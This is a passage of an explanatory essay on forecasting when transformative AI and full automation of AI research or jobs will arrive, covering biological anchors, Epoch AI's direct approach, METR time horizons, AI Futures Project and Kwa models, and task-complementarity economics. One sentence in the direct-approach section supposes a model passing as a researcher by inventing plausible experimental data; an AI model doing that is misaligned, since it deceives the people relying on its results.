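| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Each anchor has a wide distribution around its median. Cotra chose the weights by judgement and expected other people to choose different ones.

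Cotra also ruled out levels of compute that developers had already reached, as in the worked example. She set the probability to zero below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, by less at higher levels. Nobody had tried training runs in that range, but she thought some company would probably have done one if it could have produced transformative AI for a few million dollars. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

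Cotra then forecast how fast spending, hardware and algorithms would improve. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists their chances by 2036 as 2% and 45%, compared with 18% for her best guess. That difference is large enough to determine whether a decision-maker could reasonably ignore the possibility of transformative AI within sixteen years.

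### Davidson's gap

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, focuses on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all human work than to do 20% of it. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much. In the model, AI goes from doing 20% of the work to doing all of it in about three years.

This has a practical advantage over Cotra's approach. Once AI can do a fifth of all tasks, people will be able to see that it can, and only the size of the gap will still be uncertain. Four orders of magnitude is also much less than the thirteen between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors.

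To cover four orders of magnitude in three years, effective compute must grow about 22-fold a year on average. Growth is that fast in Davidson's model because investors spend more as AI becomes useful, and because AI takes over part of AI research. According to Epoch AI's essay, the model reaches full automation around 2040 with its default settings, but in 2053 if partial automation doesn't speed up research.

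So the trend depends on the threshold, although the formula $F(\log_{10} E(t))$ might suggest that the two are independent. If the thresholds are low, AI starts helping with research earlier, and effective compute then grows faster. A forecaster who treats the growth rate as fixed will underestimate the chance of an early date.

### The direct approach

Epoch AI's essay uses what it calls the direct approach to derive a threshold from loss instead of biology. It assumes that if nobody can distinguish a model's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the model must be at least as competent as they are. The question is then how much text a judge needs to tell the two apart.

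Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. Human writers would have produced the next token $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and the model with probability $q(x)$. By Bayes' rule, seeing the token multiplies the odds of a human author by $p(x)/q(x)$, so the logarithm of the odds changes by $\ln p(x) - \ln q(x)$. If a person did write the text, the average change per token is

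$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ln p(x) - \ln q(x)] = \mathbb{E}_p[-\ln q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[-\ln p(x)]$$

The first term on the right is the model's loss on human text. The second is the loss of a perfect predictor, which no training can remove. Their difference, $L$, is the removable part of the loss, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The judge therefore gains $L$ units of evidence per token on average.

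A judge who starts from even odds and wants to be 90% sure has to reach odds of 9 to 1, and $\ln 9$ is about 2.2. An ideal judge thus needs about $2.2/L$ tokens. People are worse than ideal judges, so Epoch AI multiplies this number by a "slowdown" $s$. Substituting the scaling law $L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$ into $n = 2.2\,s/L$ and solving for compute gives

$$C = \left(\frac{A\,n}{2.2\,s}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

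This is the compute needed for a model to go undetected for $n$ tokens.

A made-up example shows how sensitive the compute threshold is to the human judge's slowdown. With $L = 0.2$, an ideal judge needs 11 tokens, and a human judge who is fifty times slower needs 550. For the model to go undetected through a paper of 5,500 tokens, $L$ has to fall to 0.02. If halving $L$ takes 90 times the compute, dividing it by ten takes about three million times the compute, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. A tenfold error in the slowdown therefore also shifts the threshold by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

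The essay concludes that, with 2022 algorithms, fewer than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to train a model whose output is roughly indistinguishable from a person's over passages longer than an average scientific paper. That figure allows for research being harder to imitate than ordinary web text. It is meant as an upper bound, because a model could, for instance with reinforcement learning, automate research long before its writing passed for a person's.

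The true requirement could exceed the calculated upper bound of 10^35. A judge who only reads a paper can't rerun the experiments, so a model that invented plausible data might pass without being able to do the research. The distribution leaves about a 16% chance that the requirement is above 10^35. Its centre, 10^32, is a personal judgement, three orders of magnitude below the calculated bound.

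The essay puts the chance of transformative AI at 18% before 2030, 50% before 2045 and 78% before 2100, after allowing for regulation, wars and errors in the framework.

### Upper bounds and best guesses

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* largely as a response to Cotra, and his objection to comparing brains with AI applies to all of her anchors. He argues that nobody knows how brains or the first general AI use computation, so we can't use one to estimate how much the other needs. If he is right, none of her six anchors is relevant, and averaging them won't produce a relevant estimate.

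Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the anchors are useful for bounding the date of transformative AI, but not for pinpointing it. Once developers can afford to build transformative AI by one expensive route, somebody will probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one. This argument only requires that the expensive route work, even if the resulting AI doesn't resemble a brain.

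Yudkowsky doubted it would. He suspected the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level people might expect of a GPT-4. OpenAI's loss did stall for almost three years after GPT-4, but it fell sharply in 2026. Developers have since changed the design, so this doesn't strictly test his claim. Karnofsky had only argued that something not too far from that design would be a strong contender, and so far he looks closer to the truth.

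But a bound is less useful than a distribution. If Cotra's anchors estimate only how much compute would be sufficient, then transformative AI is at least 50% likely by 2052, and the true 50% date could be much earlier. Cotra recognised this but also saw reasons for delay, such as missing datasets, safety testing and regulation. She expected her model to overstate the chances for a year like 2025 and understate them for one like 2075, and decided to treat the result as a rough central estimate. That assumes several unmeasured errors roughly cancel out, which nothing in the anchors supports. Karnofsky's defence is also incomplete, because people preparing for a dangerous event need to know how early it could come.

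### Wide distributions and new methods

Cotra's combined distribution gives noticeable probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that this hardly reduces anyone's uncertainty. Its author believed before 2020 that advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and still believed it after reading the report. The post also points out that Cotra used single numbers for future growth in spending, hardware and algorithms. Her final distribution therefore leaves out her uncertainty about those three factors, and including it would make the distribution even wider.

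The second point is correct, and averaging $F(\log_{10} E(t))$ over the plausible growth rates addresses it. One commenter replied that this shouldn't reassure people, because more uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones.

Even a wide distribution can be informative, as the earlier example with twelve orders of magnitude showed. Suppose the probability is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^50, and effective compute has reached 10^29 without crossing the threshold. The next factor of ten then has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of crossing it, which is high for an event on the scale of the industrial revolution. The main weakness is that the result depends on the choice of endpoints and weights. Someone who rejected the evolution anchor and ended the distribution at 10^38 would get 11% from the same reasoning.

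A new method could also bypass the compute scale altogether. Effective compute can absorb a method that does the same work with fewer operations, but not one that produces abilities the old method would never reach with any amount of compute. A forecaster can add that possibility separately. If $B(t)$ is the chance that somebody finds such a method and gets it working by year $t$, independently of the compute threshold, then

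$$P(\text{arrival by } t) = 1 - \bigl(1 - F(\log_{10} E(t))\bigr)\bigl(1 - B(t)\bigr)$$

If the two routes are independent, a 30% chance of reaching the threshold through compute and a 10% chance through a new method give a total of 37%. New methods can only bring the date forward, so leaving $B$ out makes the forecast too late. But $B$ has no trend to extrapolate, so forecasters have to guess it.

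In a 2026 retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges that no such shift has occurred since Cotra's report. He considers reasoning models a visible kink in progress, but one too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. This is fair for a forecast in decades, but an advance worth several months of progress matters when forecasting dates within the next few years.

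### Correcting the growth rate

Most of the debate about Bio Anchors concerned the anchors, because the growth of effective compute seemed easier to forecast. By the mid-2020s the growth assumption could be checked, and it was much too low. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7, according to figures cited by Astral Codex Ten. John Crox compiled them from Epoch AI's data for a review of Davidson's model.

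The estimates of spending and hardware prices were roughly right. The biggest error was in algorithmic progress, which was estimated at about 30% a year but was actually about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly three quarters of the total error in growth.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 model had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no model can do yet. Alexander attributes the error to algorithms improving more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, than at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged doing very little research on this part of the model, and nostalgebraist criticized her for spending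 her time on the wrong parts.

A rough calculation shows how much this error matters. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, is at 3×10^34. At 10.7 times a year, crossing those 11.5 orders of magnitude takes about 11 years and ends in 2031. At 3.6 times a year it takes until 2041. (The full model's median is later still, so this is only a sketch.)

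With Epoch AI's threshold distribution held fixed, the chance that effective compute has passed the threshold by 2030 also depends on how fast it grows. Training GPT-4 took roughly 3×10^25 FLOP. If effective compute grows from there at 3.6 times a year from 2023 to 2030, it reaches 10^29.4 FLOP, and the chance is 19%. At 10.7 times a year, it reaches 10^32.7 FLOP, and the chance is 59%.

Alexander reports that when Crox put the corrected numbers into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030. This leaves out that Crox also lowered the threshold for full automation, from 10^36 FLOP to about 2×10^32. Faster growth alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, the lower threshold alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. The headline figure of about 2030 is an average over several scenarios, some with slower growth. So the growth rate may explain most of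 the error in Cotra's median, but in Davidson's model the threshold mattered at least as much.

Alexander thinks the history of Bio Anchors is encouraging for forecasters, since correcting one or two parameters produces a date that looks sensible today. That date agrees with what many people in the field now expect, but they could all be wrong, because nobody has observed the threshold yet.

Even if the date turns out to be right, we will learn little from it about the anchors. If effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows by a factor of 10.7 each year, it reaches 10^31 in late 2027, 10^33 in late 2029 and 10^35 in late 2031. The lowest and highest of these thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, yet somebody in 2026 might find all three dates plausible. Alexander says it is hard to tell whether Cotra's weighted average worked as intended or was just lucky.

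The evidence so far mainly rules out low thresholds. If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the lifetime anchor's median. Training compute has therefore passed most of that anchor's distribution without producing transformative AI, but Cotra had given the anchor only 5% of the weight. The short-horizon anchor is still two orders of magnitude away, and the evolution anchor is twelve orders of magnitude away.

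Crox based the lower threshold on AI systems that people could already test, rather than on biology. He guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP, and used Davidson's gaps to work out how much more compute full automation would need. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

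## Setting the threshold from measured performance on long tasks

Like Crox, several forecasters now prefer to set the threshold from what AI systems can already do, rather than from comparisons with the brain. Most of them use METR's time horizons, because a length of time is easier to compare with a job than a number of FLOP is. People who run software projects may have a view on whether replacing a company's programmers takes a model that can do month-long projects or year-long ones, but hardly anyone has an informed opinion on whether it takes 10^30 FLOP or 10^33.

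### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's task set of January 2026 has 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AXRP gives some examples. In an easy task, the model sees a few file names and has to pick the file that probably contains a password. This takes a person seconds, and GPT-2 could do it in 2019. In a medium one, the model has to write a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small table, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. In one of the hardest, the model has to repair the part of a neural network that represents words after someone has scrambled it, which takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

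To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects its ability, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which the right-hand side equals zero, so $\log_2 h_{50} = \alpha/\beta$. For the 80% horizon the right-hand side has to equal $\ln 4$, which gives

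$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.6, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

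### The trend and its weak points

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's new estimates in January 2026, based on a larger task set, showed that the doubling time depended on both the tasks and the starting year.

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
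| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses the old results for those models in both columns.)

The latest estimate comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, far above the roughly four and a half hours at which the Wharton team's logistic curve levelled off. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so it has doubled almost five times in 20 months, or about once every four months. This is a little slower than 3.6 months, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the difference may not be meaningful.

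The length of the horizon is much less certain than the doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon. Few tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the task set also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

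ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would move a threshold's date by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest pace. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that would matter more. If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take most people, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

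Equal multiples of the horizon aren't always equal steps in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to show how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many models from 2023 and 2024 had horizons in the flat stretch, so a slope fitted to those years may be too steep. But this can't explain the pace since early 2025, when the best models already had horizons of about an hour.

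METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how long a model could direct its own research.

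### From a horizon to a coding staff

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn this trend into a date. Its threshold is the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. In a later wording, the threshold is reached when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

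The forecasters first extend METR's trend. They then guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and use the guess to set $E^*$, the effective compute that the event requires. Finally, they run many simulations of the growth in effective compute, each with different assumptions, and record when each simulation reaches $E^*$.

If the trend stayed exponential, the first two steps would be enough to give a date. With a doubling time $D$, a current horizon $H_0$ and a required horizon $H^*$, the wait is

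$$t^* = D \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

The table starts from 27 hours and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if $D$ = 3.6 months | Wait if $D$ = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| One working year | 6.2 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Ten working years | 9.5 | 2.9 years | 5.6 years |

This is a big improvement on Bio Anchors because uncertainty about the threshold changes the date much less. The thresholds in the table differ by a factor of 120, but at the faster pace the dates are only about two years apart. The medians of Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, which would take more than twelve years to cover even if effective compute grew 10.7 times a year. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the job needs month-long or decade-long projects can still give a fairly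 narrow range of dates, provided the trend line stays straight at task lengths nobody has tested.

AI Futures Project lists three reasons why the trend might not hold. Growth in compute and other inputs could slow, which would slow the trend. AI could speed up AI research, or each doubling could become easier than the last, and either would accelerate the trend.

### If compute grows more slowly

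Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what the first of these would do. They assume that the horizon $Y$ depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute a company spends on experiments. Both horizons and compute had grown exponentially up to 2025. Given those assumptions, this is possible only if the horizon is a power of effective compute, and it follows that

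$$\frac{d \log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d \log(\text{R\&D compute})}{dt}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

The power law fitted two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. Models within each family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. The exponent was about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. At that rate, going from 27 hours to a working year takes about 13,000 times as much.

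The exponent agrees well with the older trend. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the exponent implies that the horizon doubles every 7.7 months. The same exponent could explain a doubling time of 3.6 months only if effective compute grew about 160-fold a year, which is hard to believe. More likely, each unit of effective compute now yields a longer horizon than it did in 2025, perhaps because of better reinforcement learning. If so, a threshold converted into FLOP using the 2025 relationship between compute and horizon is now too high.

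Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. In their projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of their doublings come after the slowdown. When compute grows half as fast, each of those doublings takes 14 months instead of seven.

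The 2029 date already looks too late, since at the November 2026 pace models would have a one-month horizon by about September 2027. The proportionality is more useful than the dates, and including human researchers doesn't change it much, since halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45%. But it assumes away the possibility that AI researchers could keep progress going without more compute, which AI Futures Project considers most important after coding is automated.

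### Whether each doubling gets easier

The third reason for a bend affects the date most. The argument is that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make their time horizon infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend must at some point rise faster than an exponential.

Suppose the first doubling takes time $D$ and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before. The time for $n$ doublings is

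$$T_n = D\,(1 + r + \dots + r^{n-1}) = D\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

If $r$ is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, $D/(1-r)$. If the first doubling takes four months and $r = 0.9$, that time is 40 months. The next table gives the time for twelve doublings, enough to go from one hour to about two working years.

| Each doubling takes | First doubling takes 5.5 months | First doubling takes 4 months |
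|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| The same time | 5.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 10% more time | 9.8 years | 7.1 years |

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original time-horizon study, examines the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Model. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

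There is little data to settle the parameter. In the multi-step formula from earlier, halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon, so steady improvement produces plain exponential growth. The horizon becomes infinite only when the errors disappear. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes might do better, because its reliability need not fall with the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian found that above 30 minutes, each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty, which is mild evidence for $r = 1$. But their data contain very few tasks longer than a day, and the forecast depends on tasks hundreds of times longer. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter precisely.

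### The forecasts and their revisions

AI Futures Project published each author's forecast separately in December 2025. Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. His simulations had a median of late 2030, which he moved later mainly to allow for mistakes in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

These dates were three to five years later than those from the group's previous model, which accompanied its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a similar milestone. Most of the shift came from changes to how the model treats the automation of research, and less of it from new evidence. The same people moved their forecast by several years while looking at nearly the same measurements, so measured horizons alone don't determine the date.

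Three months later, in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median back to an earlier date, mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

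To see how much each change matters, take a plain exponential that starts from an 80% horizon of one hour. Reaching three working years takes 69 months with the old doubling time and 50 with the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year then saves another six months. The measured part of the forecast moved the date about three times as far as the guessed part. (Kokotajlo's own model isn't a plain exponential, so his proportions will differ.)

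A single impressive model led an experienced forecaster to lower the threshold from three years to one. The revision may have been sensible, but nobody had measured the threshold before or after it, and METR's data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

The group made much the same point in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set $E^*$. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, and extrapolates the uplift minus one until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

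Coding uplift is closer than a test score to the event being forecast, but the forecaster still has to choose the level of uplift that marks the event. Suppose engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, and the excess over 1 (now 0.5) doubles every six months. An Automated Coder is then 25 months away if it corresponds to a tenfold uplift, and 46 months away if a hundredfold.

The other method extrapolates revenue and has the same gap. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calculated that if the leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion, kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The paper acknowledged that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI. If the threshold were $10 trillion instead, the date would be 1.6 years earlier.

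*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much bigger revision in November, forecasting that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, because the AI has to replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

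The main reason was METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. The group inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive simulations had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched that speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

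Filtering the simulations in this way is a bit worrying. If a model gave less than a 4% chance to what happened three months later, the rare simulations that matched may be right, or the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong, the surviving simulations would be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues look for faults in the model without reaching firm conclusions, and the simpler extrapolations offer some independent support. Most of the methods still rely on recent estimates of how much AI helps at one or a few companies, and outsiders can't check METR's estimates.

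### A share of tasks instead of a line

Kwa's model drops the time horizon altogether. It has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it doesn't look for the moment when AI can do the whole job. Instead it follows the fraction $f$ of the tasks in AI research and development that AI can do:

$$f = \sigma\bigl(v\,(\ln CS - \ln E_{\text{half}})\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

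$C$ is compute and $S$ is the efficiency of the software, so $CS$ is effective compute. $E_{\text{half}}$ is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ determines how quickly more compute turns into more automation. Rearranging gives the effective compute needed for any fraction:

$$\frac{CS}{E_{\text{half}}} = \left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/v}$$

Kwa considers values of $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, while his colleague David Rein prefers 2.1 to 4.2. For $f = 0.99$, the ratio in brackets is 99. Going from 50% to 99% then takes about 15,500 ($99^{2.1}$) times as much effective compute if $1/v = 2.1$, and about 240 million times as much if $1/v = 4.2$.

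Kwa estimates that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. The table gives the years before or after the halfway point if that growth rate holds.

| Share of tasks automated | $1/v = 2.1$ | $1/v = 4.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.8 | −3.6 |
| 25% | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 3.8 | 7.5 |
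| 99.9% | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Kwa guesses that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. AI reaches 99% in late 2029 if the share was 50% and $1/v$ is 2.1, or in 2035 if the share was 25% and $1/v$ is 4.2. Both inputs are educated guesses, but the resulting range is much smaller than 2028 to 2049, and researchers could narrow it by repeatedly measuring how much AI speeds up real work.

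All these dates assume constant growth, but growth varies in Kwa's full model. Automation frees people to work on the remaining tasks, which speeds up software research, while further improvements become harder to find. Compute also grows more slowly after 2029. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, between the two dates above.

Kwa would have liked to test the model on past data, but he thinks that probably isn't possible because AI automated so little of AI research before 2025. He built the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact year.

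Kwa's range for $1/v$ is wide compared with Davidson's gap. If $1/v$ is 1.5, going from 20% to 99% takes about 8,000 times as much effective compute, close to Davidson's best guess of 10,000 for going from 20% to 100%. If $1/v$ is 2.1, Rein's lowest value, it takes about 280,000 times as much. Accepting Davidson's gap therefore means accepting the fastest end of Kwa's range.

Treating automation as a gradually rising fraction of tasks fits its history so far better than a single threshold does, but it spreads the event over years. In the table, going from 10% to 90% takes 3.6 or 7.2 years. Anyone who wants a date still has to choose a percentage, and the last few percent matter a lot. If people do only the tasks that AI can't, and those tasks delay everything else, their work goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast, where $f$ is the fraction of tasks AI can do. That is twice as fast at 50%, ten times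 at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. A government worried about a tenfold speed-up has two to four years less to prepare than one worried about a hundredfold one.

The fraction also never reaches 100% in Kwa's model, so no company could ever replace its whole staff. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding that AI can do follows a similar curve, but by default the curve levels off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a definite amount of effective compute. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but without a ceiling above 100% the model would have no date for the Automated Coder.

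## When a job counts as automated

An employer and an economist can agree about everything a model can do and still give different dates for the automation of accounting. They may have different events in mind:

- Full coverage: AI can do each task in the job. For every task, some system produces work that the employer would accept from a person, provided somebody hands it the right files and instructions.
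- Affordable replacement: AI can do the whole job at an acceptable cost. The system also works out what needs doing next, asks for missing information and catches its own errors. All of this, including any human checking, costs less than an employee.
- The end of hiring: employers stop taking on people for the job.

Experts' dates for the later events are very unsettled. The survey that Sarma and colleagues cite gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, but a survey one year earlier gave 2164, so the date is probably not much more than a guess.

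### The last of twenty tasks

Suppose a job has $n$ tasks, and the dates on which AI becomes able to do them are independent and normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that AI can do all of them by time $t$ is

$$P(\text{all by } t) = \Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^n$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the average date $\mu$, AI can do about half the tasks, but the chance that it can do all 20 is $0.5^{20}$, or one in a million. The expected date of the last of 20 tasks is $\mu + 1.87\,\sigma$. With a standard deviation of two years, that is 3.7 years after the average one, and there is an 80% chance that it falls between 2.5 and 5.1 years after.

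The delay grows slowly with the number of tasks, from 2.3 years for a job with five tasks to 5.0 years for a job with a hundred. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the delay.

The dates are unlikely to be independent, since a better model usually helps with many tasks at once. If half the variance comes from a factor shared by all the dates, the delay falls to 2.6 years. But a normal distribution also makes it rare for one task to be automated much later than the rest, and real jobs often have such a task. An accountant who has to count stock in a warehouse, for example, has a task that depends on progress in robotics. If that task is automated ten years after the others, full coverage also comes ten years later. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Anthropic's latest model is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes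 that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many.

Affordable replacement can take longer still. Suppose AI can do the average task in a job by mid-2028, which puts full coverage in early 2032. If the system then costs ten times as much as an employee and its price halves every year, it becomes affordable in mid-2035. (These prices are made up.) A forecaster who dated the average task correctly but used that date for replacement would be seven years too early.

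### Tasks that depend on one another

Economists call tasks complementary when doing one of them badly reduces the value of doing the others well. Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The value of what a firm produces is proportional to the product of the quality of each task,

$$Y \propto q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

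which has the same form as the formula for success on multi-step tasks. Suppose an accountant does all 20 tasks at a quality of 0.99, and AI could take over one of them at 0.90. The value of the whole output would fall by 9%, while the employer would save at most a twentieth of the salary if the tasks take equal time. An employer in that position should leave the task with the accountant, even though the AI does it nearly as well.

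Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a related idea to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, growth eventually depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however fast machines get at the rest.

Partial automation can even increase hiring. Let AI do a fraction $f$ of the work for free, so that each unit of output needs only $1-f$ as much labour. If labour is the only other cost and prices fall in proportion, the quantity that customers buy grows by a factor of $(1-f)^{-\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly demand responds to price. Employment, relative to its starting level, is then

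$$(1-f)\times(1-f)^{-\varepsilon} = (1-f)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

| Share of the work AI does | Employment if $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 | Employment if $\varepsilon$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, employment grows until AI can do the last task, then falls to zero. Demand would probably stop responding so strongly well before employment had grown 4.5-fold, but employment has grown during partial automation before. The economist James Bessen found that machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of American weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth.

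In other jobs most of the value arrives before full automation. A call centre that gets 20 equally common kinds of question saves money on each kind as soon as AI can answer it, even if AI can't answer the others. With the same dates as before, the company has half the savings by the average date and 84% two years later. The last kind of question adds only 5%. Acemoglu adds up savings in this way to estimate AI's effect on output. Years before the last human operator left, the company's finance director could reasonably say that AI had automated the call centre.

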